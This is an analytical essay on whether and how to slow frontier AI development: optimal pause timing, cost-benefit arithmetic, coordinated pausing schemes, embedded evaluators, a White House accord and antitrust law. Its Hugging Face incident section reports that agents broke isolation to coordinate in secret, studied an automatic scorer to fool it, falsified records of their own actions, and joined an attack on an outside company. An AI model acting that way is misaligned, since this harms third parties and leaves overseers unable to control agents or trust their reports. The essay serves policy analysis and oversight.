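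Advocates of a slowdown need not abandon technical work, though some want to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that people are not clever enough to solve alignment, and would use a long halt to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the methods and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work. He doubts that any halt would last that long. If it ends early, somebody needs to have made progress on alignment by then, so he wants serious effort on both.

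### Why a late year may be worth more than an early one

Before 2020, alignment researchers had plenty of time but no general-purpose AI system to experiment on, and much of their work was theoretical. This suggests that a year of delay is more useful once researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) builds this idea into a model. In the model, safety improves at a moderate rate until AGI becomes possible. Researchers can then probe the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom supposes that safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months and fast for about a year after that. It then returns to its old rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow as the easy problems run out. The best pause in his scenarios usually begins when AGI is available and lasts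 from a few months to a few years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios it is even worth speeding up beforehand to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

The durations are Bostrom's assumptions, but the general pattern is plausible. It would be hard to put into practice, because developers would have to recognise the right moment while competition was at its fiercest, and the leader might have only a few months to spare. If AI was already speeding up AI research, its capabilities could also advance a great deal in those months.

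Bostrom's pause comes after a developer has a powerful system but before it releases the system widely, so the developer has to be able to control the system in the meantime. A system that could escape during testing would be dangerous from the start of the pause, which is a good reason to slow down somewhat earlier. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

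### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, but he now wants slower progress. He says the question in 2023 was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of evidence about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them another year or two before models became critically capable and they spent it on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology.

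Amodei's explanation fits the view that extra time is worth more later in AI development, but it covers only time spent on experiments. The pause proposed in 2023 would also have left time to write safety rules and set up regulators. That work takes years and did not require a model that could deceive anyone. His original objection is therefore stronger against pausing to run experiments than against pausing to build institutions.

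The reversal is also only partial. In November 2026 Amodei still rejected a halt. He dislikes comparing AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks developers can make the risk very small by training and testing models carefully and being willing to hold them back. On this view, time is useful only if it changes how developers behave.

People also disagree about how much time researchers need. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the work. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.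 If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from critical capabilities, which he considers optimistic, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

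Amodei's three-step plan includes government help with coordination, so he hopes for more than 12 weeks. But a few months, a year or two and "many years" are so different that each of these three people might reject a slowdown that another considered a success.

### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei called for slower progress because recursive self-improvement was beginning and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent here is an AI model that works through a task by itself, with tools such as a command line.

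For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. The agents seem to have been less interested in stealing the answers to their test than in learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators assessed contained false entries, all on a small scale.

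The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the numbers are approximate. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes how the findings changed Cotra's mind. Six months earlier, publicly known cases of cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening a forbidden file. Compared with those, she wrote, the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation would be much less than a takeover, but she thought one could follow if the company kept handing work to the agents.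 She also feared that later groups would hide better and that the July incident might be the last clear warning. Amodei has a more immediate worry, that 6 to 12 months after his September essay, a similar group of agents might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The blogger Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, noted that many people grew far more alarmed as details emerged, including the discovery that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to a shared message board. Two readers of Cotra's essay drew a smaller lesson. One asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on computers with no internet connection. The other suggested that the agents were not rogue in any deep sense, and that deception and teamwork were just useful ways to finish a task.

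Better isolation would probably have stopped this attack, but weak isolation does not explain why hundreds of agents joined it after recognising that it was outside their assignment. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The value of extra time does not depend much on whether the agents had a deeper purpose, because in either case alignment researchers can now study a dangerous behaviour that no model could have shown them in 2023.

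### A break-even calculation

Amodei also sees the harm in waiting. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or 0.375% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.375 percentage points. A two-year delay would have to cut it by more than about 0.75 points in total.

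| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cut in extinction risk needed per year of delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.075 points |
| 50% | 0.375 points |
| 100% | 0.75 points |

Carlsmith uses the same death rate and assumes that AI would prevent every death. He thinks a slowdown could easily achieve cuts of this size for at least the first few years, while researchers worked on the easiest problems. A cut of 0.4 points would reduce a 20% risk by only a fiftieth. But the delay itself has to produce the cut. If researchers learned nothing useful during a year's delay, 30 million lives would be lost with no reduction in risk.

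The calculation leaves out some factors that would make delay look more harmful and others that would make it look less so. It omits the illness and poverty that AI might relieve without saving a life, as well as the income people would lose if growth slowed. It also assumes that the medical benefits would arrive at once. Bostrom notes that many new treatments need long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. Some treatments might come from AI tools that a slowdown would leave alone, in which case delaying frontier AI by a year would set medical progress back by less than a year. Carlsmith thinks advocates of a slowdown should be careful with this last point, because he suspects that less powerful tools would deliver less than they hope. The benefits also depend on AI going well. If there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone, the expected loss from a year's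 delay falls from 30 million lives to 24 million.

The largest omission is future generations. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, whereas a year's delay would make very little difference to them. If their lives count, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay falls sharply. It doesn't fall to zero, because a delay also leaves civilisation exposed for longer to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove that danger completely, a year's delay would only have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to offset the extra exposure. This background risk could rise during a slowdown if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

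### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom reasons similarly but favors less delay. He compares developing superintelligence to surgery that might kill a patient who will certainly die without it.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it gives people more expected years of life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

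But most advocates of a slowdown don't have a "now or never" choice in mind. Bostrom's next model calculates how long to wait while safety improves, based on the initial risk, how fast the risk falls, and how many people die during the wait. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that rate, held constant, gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. Carlsmith thinks that is too high and uses 0.75%, which makes a large difference to the results. The table applies Bostrom's formula to an initial risk of 20%. A fall of 10% a year means that the risk drops from 20% to 18% in the first year.

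| Annual fall in the risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 10.7 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The best delay is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon finished, and also when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. A long delay makes sense when the rate of improvement is between these extremes.

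Carlsmith's death rate is more realistic for the next few years. At Bostrom's 2.5%, about 200 million people would die each year, over three times the actual number. Most people alive today are young enough to have decades left, but a constant rate spreads their deaths evenly over time. The longest delays in the right-hand column are probably somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, much of Bostrom's impatience in this model comes from one assumption about mortality.

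He adds that the best delay is longer once we account for the fact that most people would not risk the life they have for a small chance of a very long one. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens it, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also considers a developer that tests its system repeatedly, releasing it fairly soon if the tests go well and continuing to work on it if they go badly. This policy is better than any fixed delay as long as the tests are informative and the developer is willing to act on them. The false entries in the July records are a reason to doubt that the tests would be informative.

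In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He wrote in a preface that he had meant to analyse what timing would minimise the risk of extinction, but left that analysis out because the text was getting too long. Carlsmith considers ignoring future people a glaring moral omission. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis does not support any particular policy, and he does recommend a pause at the critical stage.

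However, including future generations does not by itself justify long delays. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from AI against other threats to civilisation and was surprised by how easily humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. He found that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk.

### Sudden progress after a pause

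All these calculations assume that the risk falls during a delay. It could instead rise, for example through an overhang, where progress builds up unused during a pause and comes out all at once when the pause ends.

Suppose governments forbid large training runs for two years, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over two years it would halve three times, so one chip could do what took eight before the pause. If, for illustration, the number of chips also doubled each year, developers could resume with the equivalent of 32 times as much compute. Without the pause, they would have reached the same point in smaller steps and could have learned from what went wrong at each one.

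In this example, AI is no more capable after the two-year pause than it would have been without one. The world loses practice with the intermediate systems and gains two years of safety work on the systems it already has. Whether this exchange is good depends on which teaches researchers more. A government could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. Carlsmith prefers a system in which developers have to meet safety standards before each new stage, instead of one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. The jump would also be smaller if a slowdown reduced spending on chips and the compute available for experiments.

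The danger is greatest when a pause collapses unexpectedly, because nobody controls how fast developers use the overhang that has built up. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware and governments can no longer enforce any limit. Pacing creates a smaller overhang than a pause because developers keep building and testing systems.

### Losing the lead to less careful developers

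Grace describes the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that a campaign for caution will mostly influence the most careful companies and so hand the lead to reckless ones. The same could happen between countries.

Carlsmith estimates how long a lead would last if the leader stopped advancing. At the current rate of algorithmic progress, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because there would be less compute for experiments, although AI researchers could speed up progress. He concludes that a large group of countries limiting compute could probably delay dangerous systems for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but that decades would be much harder. That would be enough for Amodei's year or two but might not be enough for Lifland.

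A company can also slow down alone by using up its lead, which Bostrom considers one of the less risky kinds of pause. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Today's leads are only a few months, so it can't last long.

If alignment might succeed, it matters a great deal who builds advanced AI, and Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Advocates of a slowdown sometimes reply that it hardly matters who builds an uncontrollable system, but that is a good answer only if alignment is certain to fail. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that democracies would slow down, lose their lead, and leave an authoritarian state with permanent military dominance. He does not conclude that they should race, but he thinks this danger could outweigh the benefits of some slowdowns.

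### Power over the brake

An institution strong enough to stop AI development would itself be powerful. Carlsmith is not very worried about this within a single country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and a regulator could likewise approve AI systems without owning them, leaving companies free to compete.

Carlsmith is more concerned about international limits. Rivals such as the United States and China have no neutral authority that both would trust, so they might merge their AI projects, or one of them might use military superiority to impose the rules. Either would give very few people control of the most powerful systems. Inspectors can find large data centres, but to be sure that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, a government would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. Bostrom adds that an exemption for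 national security could push AI work out of civilian companies and into the military, with less public oversight.

The people in charge might also never end the slowdown. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water and can always find a reason to wait a little longer. If the people deciding are always healthy and comfortable, each group may prefer to leave the risk to the next.

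Winning a race could concentrate power too. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. That would address the risks that the powers are abused or become permanent, but the expiry date could suddenly end the slowdown and release the overhang. He is unsure whether slowing down would reduce the overall danger of concentrated power, and advises people who support a slowdown for the sake of alignment not to assume that it would.

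### If the danger is overstated

Some people object to slowing down at all because they think the danger is small or imaginary. They can point out that nobody has observed a superintelligent system, and that even experts' estimates of extinction risk are opinions. The July incident injured no one and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges. On this view, developers can fix faults as they find them, as engineers have done with other technologies.

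The break-even figure shows when this objection succeeds. If the total risk of extinction is 0.1%, safety work cannot lower it by 0.4 points, so a year's delay would be expected to lose more present lives than it saves. If the risk is 10%, the delay has to remove only a twenty-fifth of it. Carlsmith criticises advocates who say that a slowdown would be justified even at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how quickly the risk would fall. He has similar doubts about demands for near-proof of safety before development resumes, because people would keep dying and other threats would remain while researchers tried to remove the last fraction of a percent of risk.

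He asks sceptics, in turn, what evidence would change their minds and what they would want to do then. A person who doubts the danger today could still support building the means to slow down, as *Pacing the Frontier* proposed, and oppose using them until the evidence is stronger. Building them would have much smaller downsides than a year's delay, but it would still have a downside for anyone whose main fear is the power of whoever controls them.

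## Agreements among AI companies to slow down together

Few companies train frontier models, so their leaders could, in principle, agree on a slower pace in a few meetings, long before a legislature passed a law or two governments signed a treaty. They would need a rule for when to slow down, a way to check on one another, and a penalty for cheating. They would also have to avoid breaking competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to limit competition.

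### How a coordinated pause would work

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers continue their work until testing shows that one of their models is dangerous, and then pause together. The open letter of March 2023 would have stopped the largest training runs regardless of what the models could do.

Developers or outside auditors first test every frontier model for abilities such as finding software flaws, manipulating people or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and any similar models, and releases none of them. The developer also holds back related research that could help others build a model with the same ability. It restricts access to similar models that customers already use. Developers cannot restrict access to open-weight models after release, so participants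 would have to stop releasing frontier models in that form.

The other developers then learn of the failure, from the company itself or through a third party, and pause work on similar models too. Alaga and Schuett expect models built in similar ways to acquire similar abilities, so if one company's model fails a test, similar models may fail it too. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Auditors could help with this, but confidentiality and antitrust law would probably prevent rivals from doing so.

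Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the threshold for pausing. A model that failed one set of tests might have to pass a harder and more varied set. This would make it more difficult for a developer to end the pause by training the model to pass the tests it had failed.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their paper leaves open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and which models count as similar to the one that failed. Both matter a great deal when one failed test stops every developer. Suppose a test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, and five developers each test four such models a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64%. A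 strict test could stop the industry so often that companies leave the scheme, but a lenient one could miss a dangerous model.

OpenAI went through roughly the first half of this sequence in August 2026, when it suspended some work on its Astra model. But no agreement required its rivals to stop work on similar models, so only OpenAI faced the disadvantages of pausing.

### Four versions and their weak points

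Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers jointly |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
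| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing relies on public pressure. Companies publish their test results before releasing a model, and outsiders press them and their rivals to stop if the results are alarming. This could begin immediately, without a contract or a law. However, a developer that chooses its own tests can choose ones its models will pass, and the public may lose interest if pauses are rare. One company that ignores the pressure may be enough to cause severe harm. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions.

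A pausing agreement is a contract in which companies promise to commission outside tests, report failures to one another and pause, and to pay a penalty if they don't. Courts in many countries seldom force a company to keep its promise and usually make it pay damages instead, so a company could choose to keep racing and pay the penalty.

The two-developer game indicates roughly how large the penalty would have to be. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a developer with a slow rival gained 0.21 by racing, on a scale where winning was worth 1. If winning were worth $1 trillion, only a fine above $210 billion would remove the incentive to race. If the developer had an even chance of escaping detection, the fine would have to exceed $420 billion, and few companies could pay that. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and adding other kinds of pressure. For example, cloud providers could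 cut off computing power to a developer that broke a pause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership.

A mutual auditor is one organisation that tests every participating company's models and tells all the companies when a model fails. They all face the same tests and thresholds, and the auditor sees enough of each company to monitor part of its compliance. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what companies might accept. But companies may not want to give one organisation the power to stop billions of dollars of business on a partly subjective judgement. If each company hired its own auditor instead, the thresholds would differ, and a company that was behind might welcome a failed test that halted the leaders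 while it caught up.

An auditor also has to know that the model it tested is the one the company releases. OpenAI's documentation showed that the version of GPT-4 it gave to outside testers was not the final one. Auditors could compare the tested and released models' answers to a secret set of questions, or check a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Companies keep updating their models after release, so auditors would need to check more than once.

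A legal requirement would give a regulator the power to investigate, impose fines and decide when work could resume. It is the only version that brings a democratically accountable body into the decision. It would also take the longest to set up, and companies could lobby to weaken it.

All four versions assume that developers can work on safety during a pause without making their models more capable, but safety and capability work are hard to separate. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and compute available for safety work during a pause, but that would also slow the safety research the pause was meant to allow.

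### Amodei's three-step plan

Under Dario Amodei's plan of September 2026, companies would limit their rate of progress all the time, not only after a failed test. They would continue to train models but take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei divides the plan into three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

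The last step, an international agreement, could be more or less ambitious, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thinks the most feasible version would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and getting them to accept a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left both sides with a deterrent.

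The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but they did not all promise the same thing. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk's whole post was "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman welcomed federal safety standards, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. The endorsements did not set a rate of progress for companies to follow.

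By early December, the companies had made the most progress on evaluators, which each company could introduce on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some training, but independently and without a common limit. Washington had moved further from cooperating with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes the president's rejection of the idea at the start of October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

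Amodei had asked from the start for governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. His follow-up essay of 30 November made this one of five principles for legislation. The other four cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses all five.

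### What embedded evaluators can see

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release and tested what it could do. They learn little about how the company trained it or what staff used it for before then. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model through training. Amodei wants these evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of the training process as well as the finished model.

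In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, would have employee-like access, including desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI has spread the work more widely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays matter more for pacing than for most safety questions, because a report that a company is moving too fast is of little use once the model is finished.

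METR now works inside two competing companies, so the industry has come fairly close to having a mutual auditor. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals, which has since become METR, could fill that role. But neither company has publicly promised to pause if METR finds something dangerous at the other.

An evaluator with good access should be able to check many promises about pace. Company records would show when a training run began, how much compute it used, and whether researchers used a new model to build its successor during a waiting period. Unrecorded work and work outside the agreed scope are harder to rule out. Six people also cannot read everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents produce, a problem METR's staff had already faced in the Hugging Face investigation.

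Even complete access would not settle what counts as slow. A company could train fewer models and make each one a bigger advance, or keep to a compute limit while its algorithms improved quickly. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Anthropic shared relative perplexity figures for its models on 4 December. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they could be one of several measures used for pacing.

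A limit on perplexity would have to be one of several limits, because perplexity reflects pretraining and would largely miss what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. A company under a perplexity limit alone could move its effort to reinforcement learning.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The media scholar Dave Karpf rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company could lose customers, staff or political support if METR published a damaging report, but METR cannot fine anyone or stop a training run. Its reports could give developers the trust they need to cooperate in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties.

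### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document now held by the American Presidency Project. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is therefore unrelated to the prohibition that campaigners proposed in 2025.

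*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that the companies accepted. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

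This is close to how large companies control their finances, and it would be an improvement at any company that lacks one of the layers. But the accord has no deadlines and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get. A company could ask its auditor a narrow question and truthfully report a good result.

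None of the four layers limits speed, either. A company could satisfy them all while training new models as fast as its chips allowed, which seems to suit the administration. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

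The accord could still lead to something stronger. According to its text, turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so. The six companies could also use their regular meetings to discuss the pace of development, but that would be risky because an accord without legal force cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law.

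### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down by itself for almost any reason, but an agreement among competitors to slow down together works much like a cartel that limits output. Customers get weaker products than they otherwise would, while the companies save money on training and need not fear losing business to one another.

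Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may refuse to consider the public benefits of an agreement that harms competition. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, an argument uncomfortably close to the one for pacing AI development.

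Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman was talking about addressing AI safety, much of which a company can do alone, so the two remarks don't necessarily show that the companies knew they needed a waiver and went ahead without it.

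The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Competitors do not break the Sherman Act by making similar decisions separately, even if each hopes the others will follow. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic later announced differed in length, timing and stated reasons, which looks more like separate decisions than a pact. The suit could influence the companies even if it fails, because their lawyers will probably advise executives to say less to one another about the pace of development.

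Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without the talks themselves creating legal risk. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. As Constantin points out, an American waiver would not protect the same companies in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, its only safe harbour for standards that competitors agree among themselves has been for sustainability.

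Some critics think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already seek such guidance from the Justice Department by describing a plan and asking whether the department would challenge it.

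Alaga and Schuett also suggest that developers could make their commitments separately, without discussing them first, and let an auditor pass on news of failed tests so that rivals never communicate directly. They advise developers not to share commercially sensitive information, restrict prices or output in ways that profit them, or retaliate against companies that stay out.

These alternatives would probably work well for sharing safety research. If OpenAI tells Google how it caught a model falsifying records, no customer is worse off. The alternatives are less likely to protect an agreement on speed, because its purpose is to make products improve more slowly than they would under competition. To slow down together, companies would need either an exemption or a law requiring each of them to slow down, and such a law would make an agreement unnecessary.

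### The charge that leaders want to protect their lead

An exemption would let the largest AI companies compete less, which is one reason people ask what those companies stand to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled, so nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself.

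Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic went ahead with it, at $83 a share according to Parekh, whereas OpenAI had said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "commercial advantage". A critic would read that as an admission of a commercial motive, but a supporter would say that protecting companies' business is the point of coordinating, since they are unlikely to slow down if they would lose their business by doing so.

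A measure can be good even if it serves the company's own interests, and some of what Anthropic has done is hard to explain as protecting its lead. It let in evaluators whose reports it cannot veto, and it held back its own next model. Companies that are behind also have selfish reasons to want a pause. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading company might dishonestly trigger pauses to hold back its rivals, but under their scheme a company that is behind could also gain by stopping everyone ahead of it. They recommend transparent tests and whistleblower protection to make both kinds of abuse riskier.

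Whether the charge is fair depends on which companies a particular rule would slow down. Suppose the leader is four months ahead. A rule that halves every company's speed leaves the gap in ability unchanged but protects the leader, because the follower now needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. A rule that delays only models that advance the frontier lets the follower continue at full speed until it catches up, so the leader loses much of its advantage. Fixed costs favor large companies, because a dozen auditors are a minor expense for Anthropic but might be a serious one for a start-up.

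Companies that negotiate in private are likely to prefer rules that protect them, whatever they believe about the danger. Karpf's objection is therefore stronger against limits that the leading companies write for themselves than against limits that an outside body sets after hearing from their competitors and customers.

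## Laws that could slow AI development

A law can bind every company on the same day, including those that would never join an agreement, and companies that obey it don't risk an antitrust suit. But it is hard to pass one in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warns that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

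### Four kinds of law

Most proposed laws would make developers meet a condition, wait for a fixed period, pay for the harm they cause, or avoid one kind of system altogether. Hardly any would limit the speed of progress directly.

| Kind of law | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A model passes a compute threshold or is ready for release | A regulator or approved auditor | Fines, a blocked release | Use the model only in-house, or train just under the threshold |
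| Wait | A developer finishes training a frontier model | The legislature sets the period and inspectors check it | Fines, court orders | Dispute when training ended, or call capability research safety work |
| Liability | Somebody suffers harm | The courts | Damages | Dispute the cause, or go bankrupt |
| Prohibition | A developer works on a forbidden system | A regulator and the criminal courts | Prison, closure of the company | Move abroad, or argue that the system does not fit the definition |

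In June 2026, Amodei proposed a condition for releasing AI models, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. In 2023 and 2024, he had supported only transparency rules, because he thought nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law would probably miss the important ones.

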